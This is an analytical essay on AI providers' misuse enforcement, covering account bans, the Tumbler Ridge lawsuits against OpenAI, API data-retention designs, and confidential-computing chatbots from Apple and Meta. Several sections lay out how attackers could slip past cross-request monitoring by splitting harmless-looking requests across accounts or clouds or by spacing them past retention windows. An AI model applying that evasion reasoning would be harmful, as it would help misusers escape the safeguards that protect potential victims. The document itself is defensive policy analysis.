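Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the same months of 2025. Part of this sixteenfold increase may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. The 2025 page mentioned only violations of its usage policy, while the 2026 page also covers violations of its terms of service and its rules about which countries it serves. Most of the bans probably have nothing to do with violence.

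Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about one in ten. In the previous six months, it overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or about 3%, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by the campaign site No AI Lockout. The company may have made more mistakes in 2026 or become more willing to admit them.

The 42,000 includes only the bans that Anthropic recognised as mistakes after an appeal. If it had wrongly banned the same share of the people who didn't appeal, the total would be about 1.2 million. The real number is probably lower, because people who were wrongly banned have more reason to appeal. Even so, if every ban for violence also triggered a call to the police, some of those calls would probably be about people banned by mistake.

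It is much harder to find out how often companies make such calls. Anthropic's report gives no number for users the company referred to the police over threats of violence. It does count reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for suspected child sexual abuse. Anthropic sent 15,079 of these in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 came from hash matching. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 126,597 for the same period.

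OpenAI also counts the requests it receives from governments. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 requests for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. These counts cover only cases in which the authorities approached OpenAI. To judge whether the company's threshold for approaching the authorities is too high, outsiders would need to know how many people it refers and what the police find when they follow up. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would work with Canada on transparency about its referrals.

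### An apology and 41 lawsuits

OpenAI has lowered its threshold for referring accounts since June 2025. Under the revised criteria, it can judge that a user poses an imminent risk even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the banned account if it discovered the account today.

OpenAI had started working with outside experts on the new criteria "several months" before her letter, and therefore before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention re-examining accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. A lower threshold doesn't help with closed cases unless somebody reopens them, and in those cases the company has already decided that the user did something wrong.

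In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Eby had already called for a single national threshold for when AI companies must alert the police.

Seven families sued in California that month, and 30 more lawsuits followed in September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports Eby's claim that OpenAI had walked away from mediation. On 21 September the province and the local school board filed their own suit to make OpenAI pay for public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school. By November there were 41 suits.

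The province's main claim is that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. British Columbia sued tobacco and opioid companies under laws written for that purpose. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the province has no such law this time and relies on ordinary California negligence law. Its argument starts from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case in which the California Supreme Court held that psychotherapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. No court has extended this duty to an AI company.

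Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that the therapist's duty should apply because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and stresses that the duty concerns a serious threat against "a readily identifiable person". This could seriously hurt the plaintiffs' case if the conversations before the ban named no victim. OpenAI's own criteria no longer require a target, but a company can choose to do more than the law requires.

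OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's protection of free speech, covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games. This argument seems more relevant to claims about what ChatGPT told the shooter than to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police.

Two of the province's other claims directly concern enforcement. The first is negligent entrustment, which alleges that OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had already banned for violent misuse. For this claim to succeed, a court would have to treat a chatbot as something a person can negligently hand to someone dangerous. The second alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. According to Sharma, it is an open question whether the authorities or the public relied on that undertaking.

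The difficulty in all these claims is showing what a warning would have changed. The province's complaint, quoted by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, states that one telephone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police "could have prevented the tragedy". For that to happen, the police would have had to find something to act on, and the attack was still eight months away. OpenAI wants the cases moved to British Columbia, partly because they involve local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation. It will presumably argue that the institutions responsible for these also had chances to intervene. The families object to the move because, they say, nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California.

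### Who gets to see the records

British Columbia's Information and Privacy Commissioner is investigating as well. The office first asked OpenAI for information and then ordered it to produce documents related to the shooting. In October 2026 the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The challenge concerns which documents OpenAI must hand over. It doesn't decide whether the company handled the user's information properly. (The same office took part in a separate investigation of how OpenAI collected training data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT* lists the provincial complaint as well-founded and unresolved.)

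British Columbia's government is suing OpenAI for not disclosing a user's conversations to the police, even though the province's privacy law is based on the principle that people must consent before an organisation collects, uses or discloses their information. Privacy laws commonly make exceptions for emergencies, but a company still has to decide what counts as one.

OpenAI also refused to give the conversations to the provincial government and asked the California court to keep them sealed. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, the ongoing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request. She noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in more than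 a month. She ordered the logs released on 8 December with narrow redactions, and held back the passages about weapons and explosives.

The user is dead, and OpenAI had its own interest in keeping embarrassing conversations out of the news. But the judge also found that the company had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, people's conversations with a chatbot may have weaker legal protection than their email.

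### Does seeing create a duty to act?

If the shooter had used an open-weight model on her own computer, no company could have warned anyone. OpenAI's staff read some of her conversations and considered them serious enough to ban her. OpenAI may have been the only organisation that had seen them, and a phone call would have taken very little effort. Someone who knows about a serious danger and can easily reduce it ought to do so, even if they didn't cause it. By this argument, the operator of a hosted app has a responsibility that the developer of a downloaded model doesn't have, because the operator is better able to see misuse.

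This argument is convincing for a conversation that trained reviewers have read and found alarming, but weaker for the far larger number that nobody has read, because a company can store a conversation without knowing what it contains.

Even after human review, many of the people reported would be harmless, because very few users are planning an attack. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 100 of them will attack someone. The automated system flags 80 of the 100, along with 50,000 people who write violent fiction, make bad jokes or are angry at an ex-partner. Reviewers then decide which of these 50,080 people to report.

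| Threshold for reporting | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 500 | 7.4% |
| Loose | 60 | 5,000 | 1.2% |

In this invented example, the looser threshold identifies 20 additional dangerous people but also reports 4,500 additional harmless people to the police, or 225 for each dangerous one. Many people would accept that if the police only had a short conversation with each of them on the doorstep. It is much less attractive if armed officers turn up, or if the police receive so many reports that they stop taking them seriously. This trade-off doesn't justify the decision of June 2025, however. If the plaintiffs are right that the reviewers wanted to report the account, it had already stood out from most of the false alarms.

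A duty to report could also discourage people from seeking help. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that many users were furious when OpenAI explained in 2025 that it might pass imminent threats to the police. Some people who describe violent thoughts to a chatbot want to get rid of them, and they may keep quiet or move to a local model if they fear a visit from the police. OpenAI tried to limit this effect by treating suicidal users differently. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that the company did not automatically refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for privacy. But the same person can be a danger to themselves and to others, as the shooter was. It is uncertain how many people a reporting duty would deter, and not reporting is also a risk because someone who confides in a chatbot may never tell anybody else.

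If a company's legal duty depends on what it knows, it also has a reason to know less. OpenAI faces another lawsuit, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account. A company worried about such lawsuits could employ fewer reviewers, delete conversations sooner or build a service whose conversations it can't read. The province's claim about carelessly performed promises also gives companies a reason not to promise to look for threats, since a company that never made that promise couldn't lose on those grounds.

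Experience with child sexual abuse material suggests that a duty to report doesn't always discourage companies from looking. US law requires them to report what they find but not to search for it, and OpenAI searches anyway, which led it to send more than 126,000 reports in six months. But the comparison makes a duty to report threats look easier to meet than it is. Matching a file against a list of known images takes little judgement, whereas a company that assesses a threat can be blamed for reporting an innocent person or for ignoring a guilty one. Not looking has legal risks too, because the province also claims that ChatGPT was defectively designed, and a company could face that claim even if no employee had read a conversation.

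## The 2026 dispute over keeping API customers' data

OpenAI's staff could review the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account because the company had kept her conversations. Many businesses that use models through an API have an agreement that the host will keep none of their data. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that these agreements made some attacks too hard to detect. They disagreed at first about what data to store and who should hold it.

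### What API hosts stored before June 2026

By default, Anthropic kept API customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days and then deleted them automatically. Banks, hospitals and law firms often wanted a shorter period. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business that lets one more supplier store its data may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts. Zero data retention (ZDR) avoids the need for these notices and contract changes.

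ZDR was never available to everyone. Anthropic approves each organisation separately, and the arrangement covers eligible APIs and the business version of Claude Code but not the consumer chat app. Some features also work only if Anthropic stores data. For example, if a customer uploads a file for use in several conversations, Anthropic keeps it until the customer deletes it.

The host also makes exceptions for safety. Besides flagged text, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even when it discards the text they checked. It may therefore know that an account set off a classifier on a given day but be unable to look up what the user wrote. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that its staff can check and report them (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

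A classifier gate still works under ZDR, but the host can't compare today's request with last week's.

### From the 30-day rule to customer-held logs

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June without offering zero data retention (ZDR) for them. This affected only organisations that had ZDR, because Anthropic was already storing most customers' conversations. Those organisations could keep ZDR for older models, but they had to turn on retention in any workspace where they wanted to use the new ones.

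By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Many businesses still declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on the model because it would have had to expose its private questions. In a risk report that August, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". It nevertheless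 considered retention essential for catching attacks that span many requests.

OpenAI, by contrast, said on 19 August that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for misuse across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, and a Wall Street Journal report that described the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

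The next day Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including representatives of the largest US banks. Customers' text would still be kept for 30 days, but in cloud storage that the customers controlled.

EFS wasn't ready, so Anthropic gave eligible customers full ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. This is hard to reconcile with the August risk report, because for almost twelve weeks Anthropic let some of its largest customers use these models without the monitoring it had just called essential. It may have reasoned that a big bank is unlikely to attack anyone. But one of Anthropic's own arguments for monitoring is that criminals steal business customers' login details, and a big bank's would be valuable to them.

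Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). It was available directly from Anthropic, through both of AWS's Claude services, and on Google Cloud (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come.

OpenAI had planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. As of early December, it does not appear to have published the paper or announced a wider rollout. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds its privacy infrastructure, argues that encryption and related technologies can support strong safety checks without routine human access to the data. Tetali also lists difficulties with such systems, including appeals,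 security incidents and software updates.

### Ten harmless requests

Both companies justify cross-request monitoring in the same way. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation alone could be ordinary research, but together they may suggest an attack.

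A longer invented example shows how much the combination can matter, and where it stops helping. Suppose a criminal wants to break into a parcel company, steal its files and demand money. The criminal uses two accounts and sends a model these ten requests:

| Account | Request | Who else might ask |
|---|---|---|
| A | Which software suppliers does this parcel company use? | Salespeople |
| A | What does this remote-access product do? | New IT staff |
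| A | Summarise this year's security notices for the product | System administrators |
| A | Explain why one of those flaws matters | Students |
| A | What do common security tools record? | Auditors |
| B | Write a script that reports a server's software version | System administrators |
| B | Draft a message telling staff about new password rules | Help desks |
| B | Write a script that lists the largest folders on a disk | Anyone short of space |
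| B | Write a script that copies folders to online storage | Anyone making backups |
| B | Write a firm letter demanding payment | Freelancers |

Suppose one customer in 10,000 is an attacker, and an attacker is three times as likely as anyone else to send each of these requests. After a single request, the chance that the sender is an attacker is about 0.03%, so a gate that blocked people on that basis would be useless.

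If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, ten of them multiply the odds that the sender is an attacker by 3^10, or 59,049, which raises the probability to about 86%. A host can calculate this only if it knows that the same person sent all ten.

If the host treats accounts A and B as two people, each has sent only five requests. Five requests raise the odds by a factor of 243, and the chance for each account is 2.4%. The criminal could get the same result with one account by sending one request a week, because a host that deletes everything after 30 days would never store more than five of those requests at once.

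Anthropic says that detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time". As Help Net Security points out in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the company doesn't argue that 30 days is the right period, and it hasn't disclosed how long a stretch of traffic EFS analyses at a time. Any limit lets a patient attacker evade detection, although in this example the attack would take more than two months.

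Stolen credentials are a stronger case for keeping some history. A thief with a bank's API key may send requests that each look normal, in which case the host can detect the theft only by comparing them with a record of what the bank usually sends.

The host could keep a short note on each request, such as its topic and a risk score, instead of the text itself. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information. He said the companies' real disagreement was over how much raw content to keep beyond such notes.

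Ten risk scores would be enough for the calculation above. But the host would have to decide in advance what to score, and the scores wouldn't show that several requests were about the same parcel company. With the full text, a monitoring system can reread the first request in light of the ninth. How many more attacks this catches is an empirical question, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give any numbers. It describes "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, including some with stolen credentials, without saying how many attempts the retained logs had revealed. (Pogorelec mentions one campaign, described in Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent targeted about 50 organisations and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.)

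The 86% is also too high, because it assumes that an innocent person who sends one of these requests is no more likely to send the others. That is false for people who test security for a living. If there are ten such testers for every attacker, and they send the same ten requests, the chance that someone who sends all ten is an attacker falls to about 9%. More monitoring wouldn't help much to tell them apart, because that requires finding out whether the parcel company hired the person.

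### Who holds the text and who gets the alert

Different people do that job in each of the three designs. The table's first column describes customers who buy directly from Anthropic, and the last describes customers who have chosen all the privacy options in EFS.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the text | Anthropic | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
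| Holds the encryption keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer supplies its own | The customer | The customer |
| Runs detection | Anthropic | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud company's on Bedrock and Google Cloud |
| Sees the alert | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI sees its category and severity | The customer |
| May read the text | Approved Anthropic reviewers, in limited cases | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer |
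| Can suspend or ban | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic or the cloud company |

Storage, keys and fully automated review are separate options in EFS, so a customer could keep the logs in its own account but still let Anthropic's reviewers look at flagged conversations.

Encryption protects the text less than the table may suggest, because software can't search a conversation for signs of an attack until it decrypts it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" doesn't mean "our systems can't see it". In all three designs, software written or run by an outside company reads everything. Without special hardware that can prove which program is running, customers have to trust that this software reports only what the company says it does. When the two new systems were first described in August, neither company had published an independent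 audit of its design.

Holding the logs still gives customers a good deal of control. They decide who can open the logs, and their own systems record each time someone does. Even if Anthropic or OpenAI later changed its policy on human review, its employees couldn't read text when they had neither the files nor the keys.

When EFS detects something, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case (unrelated to the risk arguments of the same name discussed earlier). According to Pogorelec, it contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team uses it to find the conversations in the customer's own storage and reviews them. Abdullahi reports that the team then tells Anthropic what it found.

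The work of checking alerts therefore moves to the customer. Many regulated firms asked for this, because their rules restrict who may see privileged legal papers or drug safety reports, and they already employ people cleared to see them. But customers must pay their cloud company to store the logs and to let the monitoring software read them. A bank can easily afford this, but the firm behind the study-help app may have no security team, so an alert might go to the programmer who built the product.

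### Acting on an alert without the conversation

Suppose OpenAI receives an alert that puts a customer in a "cyberattack" category with high severity, but it can't read the conversation. It could ban the customer immediately. But if the figures from the parcel-company example held, banning every customer with such an alert would ban about ten security testers for each attacker. A mistaken ban could be very expensive for a business that has built its products on the model.

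Milder responses are probably better than a ban. The developer could send the customer's riskier requests to a weaker model, make the classifier gate stricter, cap the number of requests or wait for a second alert. These measures limit the damage from a real attack and harm an innocent customer less.

The developer can also ask the customer about suspected misuse. OpenAI lets customers investigate an alert in their own systems and, if they want to appeal, share the relevant conversations. This respects privacy as long as customers are free to refuse. A customer that has lost access to a model it depends on may feel it has to share the conversations to get it back.

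Asking an honest customer works well, often better than having the developer's staff read the logs. A bank knows whether it hired testers last month, while an Anthropic employee reading the same ten requests would have to guess. Anthropic says human review of a flag is still valuable because people can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, and the customer's own staff are well placed to do both.

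The developer does lose a chance to learn. Google, for example, used what it learned from PROMPTFLUX to improve its safeguards. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use the content that EFS monitors to train its models or classifiers. If customers find that a certain kind of alert is usually wrong, or that attackers have a new trick, Anthropic depends on them to report it in useful detail.

### When the customer is the attacker

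Alerting the customer makes sense if the customer is the victim, because a company whose API key has been stolen can cancel the key within minutes of learning about it. It also makes sense if an employee is misusing the model, provided the alert reaches someone else at the company.

If the organisation itself is carrying out the attack, EFS sends the alert to the attackers. They learn that they have been detected, can work out which requests triggered the alert, and can tell Anthropic it was a false alarm. An alert that only the attacker receives therefore reduces the advantage of making attackers practise where the host can see them.

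Private Safety Processing should handle this case better, because OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can act without the customer's cooperation. It isn't clear whether Anthropic gets a copy of the alerts that EFS sends to customers. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may act against whole accounts, according to *Building safeguards for Claude*. It also keeps classifier results, even for ZDR customers, so it would probably notice an organisation that kept setting off the gate. Cross-request monitoring is meant to catch organisations whose requests each look harmless alone, but Anthropic might have to rely on such an organisation to report itself.

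A customer that stores its own logs may be able to delete evidence or refuse to hand it over, and the developer would have no copy. Gogia said that OpenAI's system detects misuse but doesn't provide a forensic record, and that ZDR shifts the burden of investigation without removing it. An investigator who suspected the customer would need a court order or the customer's cooperation to get the logs.

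For now, the main protection is that Anthropic chooses who is eligible. The banks and payment companies that helped design EFS have regulators, security departments and a lot to lose. This protection may weaken as Anthropic admits more customers, some of which may be little-known firms or front companies.

Resellers make it even harder to decide who should receive an alert. Anthropic says it is working to support other companies' products, such as coding agents built on Claude, that serve eligible customers. If an alert goes to the company that makes the product, that company may have to work out which of its own customers sent the requests and whether it is allowed to read them. If the alert goes to the end customer, it may again reach a dishonest one.

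### Amazon Bedrock's rules for each model

Cloud resale adds a host that may have its own rules. In October, AWS applied different retention rules to different models on Amazon Bedrock, although all of them ran within the same service:

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS stored to detect abuse | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed models | Requests and answers flagged by a classifier | Up to 30 days |
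| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All requests and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, for customers eligible for EFS | Nothing, until 31 December 2026 | – |
| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models | Nothing under these rules | – |

Eligible customers could also ask for full ZDR on OpenAI's closed models. Images that appeared to show child sexual abuse were an exception for every model. AWS could block them, store them for review and report them to the authorities.

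If AWS stores only flagged traffic, and none of the ten requests in the parcel-company attack looks bad enough to flag, it will have nothing to compare later. Storing only flagged traffic works better against people who repeatedly try to get past the safeguards, because each attempt may be flagged and stored. It intrudes on far fewer innocent customers than storing everything does, but it is much weaker against an attack made of ordinary requests. A host could reduce this weakness by also storing requests that are only slightly suspicious, but it would then keep more innocent ones.

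AWS runs the gpt-oss models on its own machines and could store their traffic in the same way, but its policy is not to. Storing it would presumably achieve little, since anyone who objected could download the weights and run them elsewhere.

If AWS suspected a violation, it could email the customer to ask for an explanation, and it could suspend a customer who broke the rules or didn't reply. AWS didn't share the stored text, so Anthropic had to leave monitoring on Bedrock to AWS, which hosts many models and knew less about how people misuse Anthropic's model. The EFS beta keeps this division. Pogorelec reports that on Bedrock and on Google's service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. The cloud company's staff can't read the conversations either.

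This is good for privacy, but it gives attackers another way to divide their work. If someone sent five of the ten requests through Bedrock and five through Google Cloud, each company would see a customer with a 2.4% chance of being an attacker. To connect the two sets of requests, the companies would have to share information about their customers, and these arrangements are attractive partly because they don't. The companies could exchange alerts without exchanging text, but in this example neither would have an alert to share.

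A customer's data may also be stored in an unexpected region. Bedrock can process a request in another region, for instance when the customer has turned on cross-region processing, and AWS then stores the retained text there. A company that must keep its records in one country has to check this setting before it uses a model with a retention rule.

### A court order to keep what users had deleted

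A court can order a company to keep data that it had promised to delete after a set period. In 2025, in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which had nothing to do with misuse, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had already erased. Most of the people who wrote those conversations were not involved in the lawsuit, and they had no practical way to make OpenAI follow its usual deletion schedule.

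OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers because the company had never stored their data. ZDR protected them from the order better than a short retention period would have, since a court can tell a company to stop deleting its logs but can't recover text that nobody stored.

Businesses that wanted to use Fable 5 lost this protection under the 30-day rule. Anthropic promises to delete their text after 30 days, except for anything the law requires it to keep, so a similar order against Anthropic could have covered that text. The flagged conversations that Anthropic can already keep for up to two years would be exposed to such an order for longer.

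EFS restores part of the protection, because Anthropic doesn't hold the logs and so can't simply hand them over. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company had addressed whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. The customer's own opponents in court are probably a bigger worry. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reports that businesses using Fable and Mythos with EFS must keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. A company sued during that time may have to preserve them for much longer and disclose the relevant ones. Under ordinary ZDR, the host would have had no copy, and the company could have decided whether to make one.

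## Cloud models whose operators cannot read the conversations

Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) have to trust the host's claim that nobody copied their text. *Confidential computing* is meant to let them check. The host runs the model on hardware designed to keep out even the host's own staff, and the user's device verifies what software is running there before sending anything.

Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), in 2024. iPhones and Macs do small AI jobs themselves and send larger ones, such as summarising an email, to PCC. Since June 2026, makers of apps with fewer than two million downloads have been able to apply to use it too. Meta built a similar system for WhatsApp, called Private Processing, initially for tasks like summarising unread messages. In May 2026 Meta used it to launch Incognito Chat, a general chatbot. Meta's *Introducing a Completely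 Private Way to Chat With AI* says that nobody, "not even Meta", can read the conversations. A general chatbot is much more useful to a criminal than a tool that summarises messages, because people can ask it for anything.

### From the phone to the server and back

WhatsApp protects ordinary messages with end-to-end encryption, so its servers never handle readable text. That doesn't work for a model in the cloud, which needs readable text to respond. The aim is therefore to confine the readable text to machines that nobody can look into.

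In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each server has a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that prevents anyone from copying the keys used to decrypt requests. The server runs only code that Apple signed beforehand, and nobody can add more while it is running. Apple also left out remote login and general-purpose logging, because an administrator fixing an outage could accidentally copy users' data with such tools, and a criminal with the administrator's password could use them to steal it.

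The next step is *attestation*, in which a server proves what software it is running. The hardware produces a signed *measurement*, a short fingerprint of the software that changes if anyone alters the code. Apple lists the measurements of all PCC software in a public log, and it can't remove an entry without outsiders noticing. It also publishes the software within 90 days so researchers can examine it.

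The phone checks whether the server's measurement is in the log. If it is, the phone encrypts the request so that only a small group of approved servers can decrypt it. Otherwise it sends nothing. An Apple employee who wanted a copy of every prompt would need a version of the software that saved prompts, and phones would reject that version unless Apple listed it in the log, where researchers could find it.

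After answering, the server deletes the request. It also discards the encryption keys for its data storage at every restart, which makes anything left there by mistake unreadable. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that cryptography alone can't make a server delete a request. Software has to do that, so users depend on attestation to know that the right software is running.

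Meta's system works in much the same way but uses chips from AMD and NVIDIA. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the model runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the server that the chips seal off from everything else on it, including software the owner controls. Cloudflare, an outside company, keeps the log.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, so Google now hosts requests that it isn't supposed to be able to read. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple devices still trust only software that Apple has approved. For components that could leak users' data, attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors.

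### Hiding who is asking

An internet address can identify a user even if the request is encrypted. Apple and Meta therefore send requests through a relay run by another company. The relay receives the address but can't decrypt the request, and the servers that decrypt it don't receive the address. This protection fails if the relay company and the company running the servers share what they know.

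Apple also has to make sure that only people with eligible devices use PCC. It does this with *anonymous credentials*, tokens that prove someone is entitled to a service without revealing who they are. The tokens rely on a *blind signature*, which works like signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. You put a numbered slip inside, and an official checks your identity and signs the envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip. When you hand in the slip later, the official can recognise the signature but can't connect the number to you.

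PCC does this twice. Apple's identity service checks the user's device and issues a long-lived token. The device sends this token through the relay to a second service, gets a batch of one-time tokens, and uses one for each request. The second service limits how many one-time tokens it issues and can refuse long-lived tokens on a blocklist.

Hiding users' identities also helps against hackers, because someone who breaks into a single server can't steer a chosen person's requests towards it. But anonymity can also protect thieves. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Private to Tell* that Apple couldn't distinguish someone using stolen tokens from the tokens' rightful owner. Apple has since fixed this flaw.

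### What the operator can still do

Operators can withdraw these services as they can any hosted app. Under its usage terms, Apple may disable any of its AI features at any time without notice.

Classifier gates work too, and users still can't remove them. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Meta runs a model called Output Guard inside the protected environment to check whether message summaries meet Meta's standards. But the design hides the classifiers' decisions from Meta, which can't even observe the amount of traffic to and from them, since that might reveal the result.

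Meta can therefore block a request without knowing it, and an attacker can practise getting past the gate unnoticed. Meta can still limit the number of attempts because each of WhatsApp's anonymous tokens works only a limited number of times, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

Usage monitoring is much weaker. Apple may record a request's approximate size, how long it took and which feature it used, but not its content or the account behind it. No one outside the protected servers could tell whether the ten requests in the parcel-company attack came from one person or ten. Software inside could link them through the long-lived token, but it deletes each request after answering, so it has no earlier text to compare. It may be able to compare requests within one conversation. The contents page of Apple's newer security guide, as reproduced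 by ConductAtlas, lists an agent with "bounded cross-request state" during a single connection.

Operators can also collect statistics without reading anyone's messages. Meta (2026) describes a WhatsApp feature that looks for scams on the user's phone. To find out whether it works, Meta processes a few signals in protected hardware and releases only totals, with enough random noise added that they reveal very little about any one person. *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Tandon, 2026) presents a Google system that uses a model to interpret users' data inside protected hardware and releases only noisy totals. These methods could show that requests for malware had doubled in a month, but not who sent them.

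Operators that cannot read conversations can still ban accounts based on how much they use the service. Apple (2026) told app makers that it counts requests against each user's iCloud account, and its terms allow it to restrict people for excessive use or suspicious usage patterns. Counting requests by user solves one problem with the study-help app, because a limit affects only the person who reached it and not the firm's other customers.

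A ban based on content would need a signal from inside the protected software. Apple has made such a ban possible by including the long-lived token in the encrypted part of each request. It says it doesn't currently use this token against abuse, but the software could in principle block a token without revealing whose it was. The blocked user might then get a new token, since the identity service wouldn't know whom to refuse. Dittmar and colleagues also found that PCC accepted long-lived tokens whose signatures they had erased. Unless Apple corrects this, a blocked user might regain access by altering the token.

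Neither system allows human review, as Apple and Meta describe them. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used Incognito Chat, a gate might have blocked her violent prompts, but no employee could have read them or considered calling the police.

The operator has no audit log of the conversations either. iPhone owners can turn on a report of the requests their phone sends to PCC. The report helps them check on Apple, but it helps an investigator only if the owner turned it on and the investigator can get the file. Businesses may also need audit logging or legal holds, which preserve records for a court case, but TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* notes that Meta's announcement doesn't describe either.

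### Which limits come from the hardware

Protected hardware enforces the software that the operator has approved. It could run a program that sends every flagged conversation to a review team as reliably as one that deletes everything. Most of the limits on safety work are therefore design choices:

| Limit | Main source |
|---|---|
| Staff can't inspect a request while the server processes it | Hardware, together with software that offers no way in |
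| The operator can't secretly add logging | Attestation and the public log |
| Nobody can consult old conversations | The operator's choice to delete them |
| The operator doesn't learn what the gate blocked | The operator's choice to hide the results |
| A flag doesn't lead to an account | The operator's choice of relays and anonymous tokens |
| No reviewer sees serious cases | The operator's choice not to build an exception |

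An operator could use the same hardware with ordinary accounts and let the gate report "three weapons flags on this account" without releasing the text. OpenAI plans something similar for business customers with Private Safety Processing. But the operator has to decide this in advance, because it can't go back in March and recover the text of a conversation from January.

Stricter designs like Apple's and Meta's have the advantage that they leave no exception for a court order or a dishonest employee to exploit.

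### The case for combining privacy and safety

At the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, Tetali argued that a company does not need broad access to users' data to prevent misuse, so it need not trade privacy for safety. It can instead run automated checks inside protected hardware. This can give users a stronger guarantee than a written policy, because outsiders can audit how the system handles data.

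That seems right for a gate that checks one request at a time. The difficulties Tetali lists mostly arise when something goes wrong or has to change.

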